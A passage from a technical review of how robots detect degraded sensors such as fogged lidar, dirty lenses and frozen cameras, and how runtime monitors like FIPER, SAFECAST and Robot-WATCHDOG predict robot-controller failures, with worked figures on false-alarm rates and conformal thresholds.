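The combined detector missed far more on a public collection of surveillance video with simulated tampering. On one camera, it raised an alarm in only 2.8 per cent of the tampered frames and in 4.9 per cent of the normal ones. It was not designed to detect most of the tampering, such as turning the camera. Ma and colleagues tested a trained network on footage from later days on the same camera, and it detected 89 per cent of tampered frames with a false-alarm rate of 4.9 per cent. On a second camera, no setting detected any tampering while keeping false alarms to 5 per cent.

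Even the network's good result would be hard to use. If something covered the lens 1 per cent of the time, the network would correctly flag 89 frames in 10,000 and wrongly flag 485, so only about one alarm in six would be genuine. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove scattered false ones but delay detection. A robot's camera is also harder to monitor than a fixed one, because it moves. When the robot turns from a bookshelf to a bare wall, the image loses most of its sharpness even though the lens is clean.

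Smoke and fog have a more specific effect, which is to make the dark parts of an image paler. *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026), a system that tracks a robot's position, uses this effect to estimate from each image how much of the scene's light gets through the air. The method assumes that most small patches of a clear image contain something dark in at least one colour. When the estimate drops, the system adds speed measurements from radar. A white wall or a snowfield has few dark pixels, so the estimate could be low even in clear air.

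A program can easily check the age of a reading if the sensor supplies an accurate time stamp. A frozen camera may keep sending the same picture with new time stamps, but the program can detect this by comparing successive images. Pixel noise makes two real exposures differ slightly even when nothing moves, so an exact repeat suggests that the camera has frozen. This check is worth having because frozen images did more harm than black ones in Suh and colleagues' tests with robot arms.

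Fog and heavy rain can add points to a lidar scan, as Smith and colleagues found, so counting the returns can miss a degraded sensor. The brightness and spacing of the points give more information. *Efficient Real-time Smoke Filtration with 3D LiDAR for Search and Rescue* (2023) notes that points from smoke and dust tend to be faint and thinly spread. However, a distant person in a dark coat also returns a few faint points, so a filter that deletes all such points could remove the person from the scan.

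A count of returns also doesn't show which object reflected the light. *AVD* (2026), which describes a remotely driven wheelchair, reports 2,025 lidar scans taken in clear air, mist and fine dust, and with a thin film over the sensor. Every scan contained some returns from ahead, but the room was cluttered, and those returns may have come from the background. The test therefore cannot establish that the lidar detected the obstacle in front of it.

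### Dirt on the lens

Dirt on a car's camera matters less over the sky than over the road, so a detector needs to locate the dirt as well as detect it. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, trained networks to label every pixel of a car camera's image as clean or as covered by transparent, semi-transparent or opaque dirt. Their best network in the main comparison labelled 94.0 per cent of pixels correctly. An earlier method that labels blocks of 4 by 4 pixels scored 87.4 per cent, but on a different and much larger set of images.

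Beránek and colleagues also found problems in the data. The 5,000 public images, from the WoodScape collection, came in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the original split put frames from the same run in both the training and test sets. A network could therefore score well by recognising a scene it had already seen, so they kept each run within a single set. They also found obvious labelling errors in 685 images, unclear labels in 519 more and inconsistent ones in about 1,375. They removed doubtful images from some training sets but not from the test set, so the 94 per cent figure measures agreement with imperfect labels.

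Accuracy also does not distinguish misses from false alarms. About 39 per cent of the pixels in the public images are clean. If the test set had the same mix, an error of 6 per cent could mean that the network labelled a tenth of the dirty pixels as clean or flagged 15 per cent of the clean ones as dirty. It could also mean that the network only confused one grade of dirt with another, which would matter much less. Most cars have far cleaner lenses than those used for these images, so on the road the false-alarm rate would largely determine whether drivers put up with the system.

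### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A reading can look normal and still be impossible. If a robot is 5 metres from a wall and its wheels turn far enough to bring it half a metre closer, the next distance reading should be about 4.5 metres. The difference between the actual reading z and the prediction ẑ is called the residual, and a residual test compares its square with the expected variance S:

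q = (z − ẑ)² / S

S includes the sensor's normal noise and the uncertainty of the prediction. Suppose the reading is 5.4 metres, which is 0.9 metres more than predicted, and the expected spread is 0.3 metres. Then q is 0.9² / 0.3², or 9. If the errors follow a bell curve, q exceeds 6.63 only 1 per cent of the time for a healthy sensor, so the program flags the reading.

At ten readings a second, a false-alarm limit of 1 per cent still means that a healthy sensor sets off a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The test also misses faults, because noise can cancel part of an offset. In this example, it would miss a constant offset of 0.9 metres in about a third of single readings and one of 0.3 metres in 94 per cent. Averaging ten residuals before testing would cut the misses for the smaller offset to 28 per cent if the noise in each reading is independent, but it would delay the alarm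 by up to a second.

Slow faults are harder to catch because the prediction can drift along with the sensor. Suppose a faulty distance reading rises by 1 centimetre each time, and the program moves its prediction a fifth of the way towards each new reading. The residual then levels off at 5 centimetres and q at about 0.03. After 100 readings the sensor is wrong by a metre, and the test still has not detected the fault. Ma and colleagues' rule of excluding suspect images would not help, since it takes effect only after an alarm. The program must base its prediction partly on an input that does not share the fault, such as the turning of the wheels.

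### Detecting smoke with a learned prediction

A network can learn what healthy lidar data normally look like, even though an engineer may not have a formula that predicts them. In *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained it only on data from clear air, so it should reconstruct smoky data poorly.

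The network takes twelve numbers for each scan. Six describe how many points the scan contains and how densely they fill the space. The others include the scan's age, the brightness of the returns, the robot's rotation and the distance between the lidar and radar estimates of the robot's position. The system averages the squared reconstruction error over the last 100 scans and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold that only 1 per cent of the healthy training examples exceeded. The robot then takes its position from radar and a motion sensor instead of lidar.

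If the scans stop, the reconstruction error stops changing, so a separate rule raises an alarm whenever the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old.

The researchers drove a robot along two routes through underground tunnels, each once in clear air and once in dense smoke. On one smoky route, the system switched to radar after 78 seconds, and the lidar data went stale after 130 seconds. The lidar-based position estimate eventually diverged by about 18 kilometres. Without the six measures of point number and density, the system switched at 125 seconds, only 5 seconds before the data went stale. Removing the comparison between lidar and radar made almost no difference. In clear air, the system kept using lidar on both routes.

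Mukherjee and colleagues had no independent record of the robot's position, so they could not check whether the 52-second advance warning was well timed. The lidar may already have been unusable at 78 seconds, or it may have remained good for most of the next minute, in which case the early alarm was partly false. Small differences between the versions also mean little. With the 1.5-second rule turned off, the system switched slightly earlier, at about 77 seconds, although removing one of two alarms should never make the first alarm come sooner. Because the detector scores 20 seconds of data at a time and then averages its last 50 scores, it suits gradually thickening smoke better than a sudden splash of mud.

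Possenti and colleagues point out that most fault detectors are trained on bad-weather data, in which hardware and software faults are poorly represented. Their toolkit adds 94 kinds of artificial fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings and labels every affected frame. Developers can use those labels to calculate how often a detector misses each kind of fault.

### Why a second sensor may not help

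Comparing two sensors can expose an error that would look plausible from one sensor alone. If lidar places a car 40 metres ahead and radar places it at 55, at least one must be wrong, but the comparison does not reveal which. A camera estimate of 54 metres would suggest that the lidar is wrong. The readings must also refer to the same moment, or two correct measurements of a moving car will differ.

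One diagnosis method that Possenti and colleagues describe treats radar as the healthy reference for the camera and lidar, so it doesn't need a vote. This is reasonable in fog, but less so when water has collected on the radar's cover.

The usual argument for adding sensors assumes that they fail independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives the probability that n independent systems all fail as the product of their separate failure probabilities. If two independent sensors each fail on 1 per cent of readings, both fail on one reading in 10,000.

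A shared cause can make joint failures much more common than that figure. If fog is present 1 per cent of the time and disables both sensors in half of those cases, fog alone causes 50 joint failures in 10,000 readings. The 1 per cent is realistic, since fog or mist was present for about that share of the time at the British test site. Panwar and colleagues reproduce this problem in *FogDrive* by adding the same density of fog to the camera and lidar data in each frame.

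A third sensor does not always show which sensors are degraded. If fog hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar while the radar still detects something, a majority vote rejects the only correct reading.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defends a weaker version of independence, in which fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar but cause different mistakes. For example, a camera might miss an object while a lidar reports one that does not exist. This is only partly true, because fog also weakens lidar echoes, so both sensors can miss the same object.

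The software that interprets the readings can introduce a shared weakness of its own. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks separately to classify small images and measured how often they made mistakes on the same ones. Even with different designs and training data, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60, where 0 is what independence would give. For two systems with the same failure rate p and an error correlation ρ, the probability of a joint failure is

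p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

If p is 1 per cent and ρ is 0.6, both would fail about 60 times in 10,000. Using different views of three-dimensional digits to stand in for different sensors reduced the correlation but did not make the errors independent. These were simple academic tests, so the 0.60 should not be applied directly to a car.

Independence between parts also reduces how much testing a developer needs. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million cases takes about 3 million tests without a failure. If the system fails only when two independent parts fail together, each part has to fail less than once in a thousand cases, which takes only about 3,700 tests per part without a failure. The smaller number is enough only if the developer can show that the failures are independent.

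Combining sensors can make a fault harder to notice. Possenti and colleagues warn that systems built to tolerate a degraded sensor do not necessarily identify it. For example, a car may drive well on radar while mud covers its lidar, so nobody notices the blocked lidar until the radar also fails.

### A map of reliable depth readings

Rating a whole sensor with a single health score wastes good data when only part of the image is bad. Tsai therefore trained a network to rate the reliability of each pixel in a depth camera's image from 0 to 1, so that a robot could ignore reflections on a polished floor and still use the rest of the image.

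Nobody could label the reliability of millions of pixels by hand, so Tsai calculated the training targets from the robot's own movement. The method combines each depth image with the four before it, after redrawing the earlier ones from the robot's current viewpoint. A separate lidar and the wheel sensors supply the robot's position, which keeps glare in the depth camera from corrupting the alignment. The method discards depths that come from hidden or moving surfaces or fail a residual test with a limit of three typical errors. If at least three values remain for a pixel, their median becomes the reference depth D\*. The target reliability is then

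R\* = exp(−|D − D\*| / σ)

where D is the measured depth and σ is the camera's typical error at that distance. A perfect match gives 1, an error of one σ gives 0.37 and an error of three σ gives 0.05. A hole in the depth image gets 0. Because σ grows with distance, the network does not learn to treat the ordinary noise of distant readings as glare.

The trained network predicts reliability from the colour image, the depth image and the change in depth since the previous frame. On images not used in training, its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 0.87. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the network would miss about 13 per cent of the corrupted pixels. Processing takes 16.5 milliseconds per frame on the robot's small computer, about half the time between frames.

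The navigation program rejects pixels with a reliability below 0.3. Each accepted pixel contributes evidence e to a cell of the map:

e = 0.5 + R · (o − 0.5)

Here o is 1 for an obstacle and 0 for free space, so evidence from an unreliable pixel stays close to the neutral value of 0.5. In each frame, the cell's value moves 15 per cent of the way towards the average evidence, and the program marks an obstacle when the value exceeds 0.7.

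A rejected pixel adds neither an obstacle nor free space to the map. The map cell keeps its earlier value or stays unknown, and the route planner treats unknown cells as closed. The program therefore does not map a hole in the depth image at a glass door as an open doorway. If more than 40 per cent of the pixels are unreliable, the program also lowers the robot's maximum speed from 0.5 to 0.15 metres a second, which gives the camera time to view the scene from slightly different positions.

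Tsai compared this method with others in severe glare:

| Method | Marked obstacles that did not exist | Real obstacles mapped as free space | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary depth mapping | 43.2% | 1.2% | 28.6% |
| Strict confidence filter | 8.5% | 0.8% | 55.1% |
| Network that fills in missing depth | 9.2% | 6.5% | 81.5% |
| Reliability map | 5.6% | 1.8% | 91.4% |

The strict filter missed the fewest real obstacles but left so much of the floor unknown that the robot often had no route. The network that fills in missing depth gave the robot more room, but it marked real obstacles as free space more than three times as often as the reliability map did.

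The reliability map still missed slightly more obstacles than ordinary mapping, perhaps partly because of its update rule. Obstacle pixels with a reliability of 0.4 or less supply evidence no higher than 0.7, so they cannot push a cell over the threshold on their own. A real obstacle that shows up only in such pixels would stay off the map.

Collisions fell from 14 in 98 runs with ordinary mapping to 1 in 105, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The two sets of runs differed in both the map and the speed rule, so the comparison does not measure their separate effects. The robot spent about 3.5 seconds per run in slow mode, enough to cover roughly half a metre of a 10-metre route. The map therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement, unless the collisions were concentrated in that half-metre.

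All the main tests used one type of depth camera on one robot, in places where the reflective surfaces did not move. When Tsai left glass walls and automatic doors out of the training data, the share of false obstacles rose only from 5.6 to 7.2 per cent, so the method carried over to an unfamiliar material, but it has not been shown to work with another kind of sensor. Large mirrors, wet floors and glass façades can also make most of the view unreliable at once.

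The training targets can also be wrong. At 30 frames a second, five consecutive frames span 0.13 seconds, in which the robot moves at most 7 centimetres. A false surface that hardly changes over that distance would look nearly the same in each frame, and the method would label it reliable.

### Switching to another source

Detecting a bad sensor is most useful when the robot has something else to rely on. *Resilient Odometry via Hierarchical Adaptation* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Super Odometry, which tracks a robot's position with cameras, lidar and a motion sensor. When conditions are slightly degraded, it selects the clearest features in the camera image. If lidar cannot measure movement in one direction, as in a long corridor, the system gives the camera more weight in that direction only. In worse conditions it drops a sensor altogether, and if both camera and lidar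 fail, it relies on the motion sensor.

To find the weak direction, the program works out which of six movements (three shifts and three rotations) each lidar point helps most to measure. Its confidence in movement i is

cᵢ = 6 · Nᵢ / N

where Nᵢ is the number of points assigned to that movement and N is the total. If the points are evenly divided, every confidence is 1. If only 50 of 1,000 points in a corridor help to measure forward movement, confidence in that direction is 0.3. Because the formula uses shares, it would not register a lidar that lost nine-tenths of its points evenly in all directions.

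Zhao and colleagues tested the switching by holding cardboard in front of the sensors. With the side of the lidar blocked, its weight for sideways movement fell to 60 per cent and the camera supplied the rest. With the lidar fully blocked, its weight fell to 10 per cent in every direction. When they blocked the camera instead, the lidar's weight went back above 90 per cent. The largest position error in the 10-minute test was 18.4 centimetres.

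The system disables a sensor when its contribution stays below 10 per cent for 2 to 4 seconds. A robot moving at one metre a second travels 2 to 4 metres in that time, but the bad sensor already has little influence on the estimate.

In the most varied test, a legged robot walked 2,966 metres around a university campus in about 46 minutes and met 13 kinds of difficulty, including smoke, darkness, white walls, glass corridors, lens flare and steep, unlit stairs. At the end, its position estimate was off by 20 centimetres. That is very small for the distance, but it comes from a single run, and the error at the finish can be smaller than the errors along the way because drift in opposite directions cancels.

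The motion sensor is the last resort because smoke and darkness do not affect it. With ordinary methods, its position error grows so quickly that it would soon be useless. To limit this error, Zhao and colleagues trained a network on more than 100 hours of recordings from wheeled, legged and flying robots and from people carrying sensors. The network estimates speed from the pattern of movement and continues to learn while the camera and lidar are working. On legged robots, its error was less than half that of the best alternative. The system can run on the motion sensor alone for up to a few minutes.

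Switching works less well when a faulty sensor's data still looks good. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Super Odometry depends heavily on accurate calibration and timing. A lidar that has shifted in its mount still produces plenty of sharp, well-spread points, so the program could give it full weight even though every position is slightly wrong.

A good position estimate can keep a learned controller's height map aligned while smoke hides the ground, but it does not supply the missing ground measurements. A controller trained to steer from camera images cannot use radar points instead unless its developers have trained it to do so.

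## Detecting that a controller's decisions have become unreliable

An alarm that sounds whenever a robot encounters an unfamiliar scene can stop runs that would have succeeded and miss many failures. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated arm that had to push two blocks into boxes of matching colours. The arm still succeeded in 57 per cent of runs when they changed the sizes of the blocks and moved the boxes, and it failed in 11 per cent when they changed nothing. In another task, pushing a T-shaped object into position, the controller failed in 60 per cent of the unchanged runs.

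A controller monitor tests whether the controller can still act well on a sensor reading, while the checks in the previous section test whether the reading itself is good. The monitor calculates a score at each step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The score can be based on the network's outputs, its internal features, its planned actions or the robot's subsequent movements.

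### Confidence and disagreement

Some controllers choose from a fixed set of actions, as RT-2 does with its action symbols. The network calculates a number zᵢ for each option i and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The network's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any action. If "left" scores 4 and "right" scores 1, a softmax gives a confidence in "left" of 95 per cent. Low confidence is the warning that needs the least computation, because the network already calculates these probabilities.

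A network's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the network is right, so that 90 per cent of the decisions made with 90 per cent confidence are correct. Developers can check this only on data with known answers, and a network that is well calibrated on clear images may be poorly calibrated on foggy ones. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) points out that softmax confidence does not account for occlusion or distribution shift.

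Confidence can stay high on a corrupted image partly because the probabilities always add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between the numbers. No option stands for "this image is unusable". If glare doubled both numbers in the example, from 4 and 1 to 8 and 2, the confidence would rise from 95 to 99.8 per cent. A developer can reduce overconfidence by dividing all the numbers by a constant. Dividing the original 4 and 1 by two lowers the confidence to 82 per cent. But a constant chosen on clear images may be wrong for blurred ones.

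An ensemble is a group of networks that a developer trains separately for the same job. With M networks, actions aₘ and average action ā, their disagreement is

D = (1/M) Σ |aₘ − ā|²

The networks tend to agree where they have training data, because they all had to fit the same examples, but training does not constrain them to agree elsewhere. If five networks output steering angles of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1 degrees, their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.4. If they output −10, 4, 12, 0 and −6 degrees, it is 59.2, although their average, zero, looks harmless.

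Separately trained networks can also make the same mistakes, as Gottschalk and colleagues found. For example, five walking controllers might all step off a ledge if the floor usually continued behind the ledges in their training data. Ensembles are also slow. OpenVLA runs about six times a second, so five copies taking turns on one graphics card would make little more than one joint decision a second. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Kumar and colleagues say that dropout often gives poorly calibrated estimates, and that ensembles are better calibrated but need a lot of computation.

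### Distance from familiar features

Before a controller chooses an action, its encoder turns the images into a list of numbers called features. A monitor can measure how far these features are from those of earlier successful runs. One method sorts the earlier features into 64 clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre. Another trains a network to estimate how common a set of features is.

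Römer and colleagues use random network distillation, which works with two small networks. One, g, has random weights that never change. The developer trains the other, f, to copy g's output on features from successful runs. For new features x, the score is

s = |f(x) − g(x)|

The output of g has no meaning in itself. Because f has learned to copy it only for familiar features, the difference between their outputs should grow when x is unfamiliar.

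The argument for using the controller's own encoder is that it filters out details the controller does not need, including some visual noise. Römer and colleagues found that their method worked much better on the encoder's features than on raw images. The main objection is that distance measures how unfamiliar a scene is rather than how dangerous it is. In Römer and colleagues' tests, the clustering method caught 99 per cent of failures but also raised an alarm in 76 per cent of successful runs.

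An encoder can also hide the fault. If fog conceals the only pedestrian on a road, the features may be much the same as those of an empty foggy road. A frozen image was normal when the camera took it, so its features may look familiar too.

### Plans that contradict each other or scatter

Controllers that build their actions from random starting numbers can produce different plans from the same observation. Agia uses this variation in STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), which measures whether successive plans agree. At each planning step, the program draws a batch of possible plans. In the T-pushing task, each plan contains 16 actions and the robot carries out eight before planning again. The last eight actions of the old plans therefore cover the same moments as the first eight of the new ones.

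STAC compares the two batches over this overlap with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = avg k(x, x′) + avg k(y, y′) − 2 · avg k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are old plans, y and y′ are new ones, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 for identical plans towards 0 for very different ones. The result is 0 if the two batches are the same, and close to 2 if each batch is tightly bunched but the two are far apart. STAC adds up these results over the run, so a controller that keeps changing its plan gets a high score.

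A robot can also act consistently without making progress, for example by pushing steadily against a closed drawer. Agia therefore combines STAC with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) object in *Robot-WATCHDOG* that STAC cannot detect failures visible only in the robot's surroundings, and that a vision-language model is too slow for continuous control.

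Römer and colleagues raise a different objection. Suppose half of the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right. Once the robot has started left, all the new plans go left too. The STAC score jumps, although nothing is wrong. They instead measure how scattered the plans are at a single moment. Their program divides space into small cells and calculates the entropy

E = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of plans that put the gripper in cell i. It adds up the entropy over all the future steps in the plan. If the plans are split between two cells, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the cells are. If they are spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, it is 3 bits. A clear choice between two good routes therefore gets a lower score than general indecision.

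Varied demonstrations can make the plans differ even when the controller is working properly, which raises the threshold and makes failures easier to miss. Neither STAC nor entropy would detect a controller that is consistently wrong, because its plans agree. For example, a dirty lens might make every plan head for the bowl's usual place.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from successful runs. The developer records n successful runs that were not used to build the monitor, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these scores from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, with

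k = ⌈(n + 1) · (1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean "round up". With 100 runs and a limit of 5 per cent, 101 · 0.95 is 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th smallest score.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five, which has a probability of 5/101, or 4.95 per cent. Using the 95th smallest score as the threshold would raise that probability to 5.94 per cent, just over the limit.

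Taking the highest score in each run makes the limit apply to whole runs. If each step independently had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 92 per cent of successful 50-step runs would have at least one.

The scores need not follow a bell curve, but the old and new runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change of task, camera or weather can break this condition. The 5% limit on false alarms holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs. For any particular set of 100 runs, the true false-alarm rate will typically be about two percentage points above or below 5%.

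Conformal prediction does not guarantee that the monitor catches failures. A monitor with random scores would stay within the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and catch about 5 per cent of failures. The limit also may not hold in fog. If the highest scores follow a bell curve and fog raises all of them by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 26 per cent. If fog lowers them by the same amount, false alarms almost disappear, but the monitor is also more likely to miss a failure.

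### FIPER's tests on five tasks

FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues built, combines the feature score with the entropy score. It adds up each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. If each score alone has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, the combination does too. But FIPER misses any failure that does not raise both scores.

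They tested it on three simulated tasks and two real-robot tasks, and compared it with STAC. Alarm times are averages, given as a share of the maximum run length.

| Task | What changed | FIPER: failures caught | FIPER: false alarms | FIPER: alarm time | STAC: failures caught | STAC: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | Block sizes, box positions | 75% | 43% | 32% | 9% | 14% |
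| Stacking blocks (simulated) | Block sizes, target position | 84% | 38% | 28% | 35% | 4% |
| Pushing a T (simulated) | Size and shape of the T | 98% | 56% | 32% | 49% | 7% |
| Folding a rope (real arm) | Position and twist of the rope | 100% | 30% | 33% | 69% | 36% |
| Pushing a chair (real mobile robot) | Starting position of the chair | 100% | 7% | 27% | 100% | 25% |

On average, FIPER caught 92 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 35 per cent of successful runs. STAC caught 52 per cent of failures, raised false alarms in 17 per cent of successful runs, and was less accurate overall. Each real-robot task had only 20 test runs. The researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on the same tasks used for testing. FIPER can be trained without examples of failure, but a developer would need some to choose these settings.

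The conformal guarantee covers the single constant threshold used for STAC's figures in the table, but not the thresholds used for FIPER's, which were set separately for each time step. With two types of threshold that the guarantee does cover, FIPER caught 72 and 59 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 16 and 13 per cent of successful runs. Those false-alarm rates are still well above the researchers' limits of 1 to 10 per cent. Many test runs involved altered scenes, unlike the calibration runs. The researchers also used the same runs to train the feature score and to set its threshold, which breaks a condition of the proof. They had only ten such runs for the real robots, so the lowest limit that conformal prediction could guarantee there was 1 in 11, or 9.1 per cent.

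An alarm 30 per cent of the way through the allowed time may give much less warning than the remaining 70 per cent of that time. Most failed runs continue until the time limit, but the robot may have made the decisive mistake much earlier. When the researchers twisted the rope, for example, the problem became visible only after the arm had laid down one end and the rope had sprung back. In the chair task, the average alarm came at about step 6 of a possible 22, but the average run lasted only eight steps.

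Accuracy can make a monitor look better than it is, because an alarm at the end of a run may be correct but too late to prevent failure. Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores over the whole run, as STAC was designed to do, could raise accuracy but delayed detection. The totals identified failed runs mainly because those runs lasted longer.

### Classifiers trained on past failures

A developer with recordings of failed runs can train a classifier to recognise signs of failure. SAFE, a method for VLAs, passes the model's internal activations at each step to a small network, which estimates the risk that the run will fail. Unlike a distance score, the classifier can learn which unfamiliar situations are harmless.

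Römer and colleagues warn that collecting the failures this approach needs could endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that the range of possible failures is too wide to record. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem by making small, deliberate changes to known tasks. They add distracting objects or rephrase the instruction, run the VLA again and label the result. They use these runs both to train SAFE's classifier and to set its threshold.

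The tests on a real Franka arm used the VLAs π0 and π0-FAST, with new objects and tasks, clutter, changed lighting and different starting poses. The simulated tests used OpenVLA and π0 on LIBERO-Plus. The table gives F1 scores averaged over false-alarm limits from 10 to 90 per cent.

| Model and setting | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.753 |
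| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| π0, real arm | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.541 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four cases. For π0 on the real arm, however, its F1 score was lower at every setting than that of a program that raises an alarm on every run. F1 doesn't count successful runs that correctly raise no alarm, so it favours constant alarms when most runs fail. A constant alarm would be useless in practice, but the comparison shows how many failures SAFECAST missed.

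In simulation, the π0 results are much better. Of the runs, 36 per cent failed, and both detectors caught practically every failure. These figures and the F1 scores imply that, with the limit set at 10 per cent, SAFE raised a false alarm in about 27 per cent of successful runs and SAFECAST in about 13 per cent. The scores do not measure how early the alarms came.

Rajaprakash and colleagues tried adding simulated training runs in near-darkness, warm dim light and cool bright light, and others with new table colours. The resulting detectors generally did worse than the version trained with only distracting objects and rephrased instructions. This may be partly because the number of training steps stayed the same, so the classifier had less practice on each kind of change. The researchers also acknowledge that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee when conditions change.

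### Tracking objects instead of comparing images

Rolland and colleagues argue that many failures involve normal movements and clear images but the wrong relation between objects, such as a cup on the wrong side of a plate. Their monitor, Robot-WATCHDOG, uses a vision-language model to find the relevant objects in the first image. A tracking program then follows the centre of each object and of the gripper.

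Their more accurate scoring method needs no training. It adds two quantities:

- **Path:** how far each object is from the nearest path that the same kind of object took in successful demonstrations, with more weight on recent positions.
- **Coordination:** how much the correlations between the objects' movements differ from those in the demonstrations.

They tested it on recordings of six tasks with real robots. Four came from BotFails, a public collection made by people operating a robot by remote control. The failures included misplaced, swapped and dropped objects, and some recordings contained a harmless extra object.

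| Task | Steps with a failure caught | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a table (BotFails) | 70.1% | 11.8% |
| Storing dishes (BotFails) | 72.8% | 19.8% |
| Sorting fruit and vegetables (BotFails) | 100% | 13.6% |
| Sorting groceries (BotFails) | 76.6% | 3.4% |
| Setting a table (ALOHA robot) | 95.2% | 8.4% |
| Sorting waste on a conveyor (SO-100 arm) | 55.1% | 10.3% |

On BotFails, a monitor based on how common the observations were, caught 89 per cent of failure steps but also flagged 73 per cent of normal ones. On the conveyor, a simpler comparison of the objects' paths worked better than Robot-WATCHDOG. It caught 72 per cent of failure steps and flagged 14 per cent of normal ones.

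These are percentages of steps, so they are not comparable with FIPER's, which are percentages of runs. If the false alarms were scattered across runs, a monitor that flagged 10 per cent of normal steps could interrupt almost every run. Rolland and colleagues also averaged these results over conformal limits of 80 to 95 per cent, which would permit a false alarm in most successful runs. With the limit at 5 per cent, the monitors in the comparison flagged between 0.2 and 3 per cent of normal steps. Robot-WATCHDOG takes about 30 milliseconds to process an image, but this does not show how long before a failure the monitor raises an alarm.

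Robot-WATCHDOG depends on a working camera, but its tests did not include degraded images. If the tracker loses an object, the program repeats the object's last position, so a covered lens would make everything appear to stop. The path score might hardly change, because it leaves out stretches in which an object does not move.

FIPER's tests also changed only the scene. SAFECAST's tests came closer to degraded sensing, because the real arm worked under changed lighting and LIBERO-Plus includes blur, fog filters and moved cameras. But Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled the results for all changes. None of these tests shows how well a monitor detects failures caused by a frozen camera, a dirty lens or fog. Suh and colleagues' recordings of arms receiving black or frozen camera images would be a good place to start testing this, because the failures were frequent and the researchers knew when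 each fault began.

### Thresholds that depend on context

A monitor with a single threshold can have very different false-alarm rates in different conditions. If 80 per cent of runs take place by day, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent by day and 21 per cent at night still meets a 5 per cent limit on average. A developer could set separate thresholds for day and night, but a 5 per cent limit requires at least 19 successful runs in each condition, so ten combinations of light and weather would require at least 190.

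Kumar and colleagues use a network to adapt to context without dividing the data into groups. They apply it to the safety margin that a robot keeps from obstacles. The margin at each point w of a route is

τ = max(r, f(w) + q)

where r is the robot's radius, 17 centimetres, and f is a small network that predicts a margin from 20 features, such as the width of the passage and the distance to obstacles. The offset q comes from conformal calibration and corrects margins that would otherwise be too small too often.

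They tested the method in five simulated environments, with lidar that missed glass 18.8 per cent of the time, occlusion that hid 57.5 per cent of obstacles, and position errors that were typically half a metre. The robot reached its goal in 91.5 per cent of trials with adaptive margins and 87.8 per cent with a fixed conformal margin. Compared with no added margin, routes were 4.5 per cent longer with adaptive margins and 12.2 per cent longer with the fixed one. With adaptive margins, the robot passed closer to obstacles in places the network rated as safe, so it spent slightly more of its route within 20 centimetres of an obstacle (2.9 against 1.8 per cent).

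The same idea could make an alarm threshold stricter in daylight and looser in rain, but Kumar and colleagues did not test alarms. The conformal guarantee would still hold only on average, and only for conditions like those of calibration. A degraded sensor can also corrupt the context. The network calculates clearance from the obstacles the robot has detected, so an undetected glass wall makes a passage seem wider than it is, and the margin shrinks when the robot needs a larger one.

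### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

Suppose 2 per cent of runs fail, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of them with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. In 1,000 runs, 20 fail and the monitor catches 18. It also raises an alarm on 49 of the 980 runs that succeed. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27 per cent, are real.

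If the same 2 per cent of runs failed, only about 5 per cent of alarms would be real at FIPER's average rates. In the rope task, where half of the runs failed, FIPER's figures imply that about 77 per cent of alarms were real. Tests with many failures therefore make a monitor look more trustworthy than it would be on a reliable robot. For half of its alarms to be real when 2 per cent of runs fail, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of failures needs a false-alarm rate below about 1.8 per cent. Conformal prediction can guarantee a limit that low only with at least 54 successful calibration runs.

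If fog raised the share of failed runs to 30 per cent and left the monitor's rates unchanged, 89 per cent of alarms would be real. If it also raised the false-alarm rate to 26 per cent, as in the earlier example, 60 per cent of alarms would be real.

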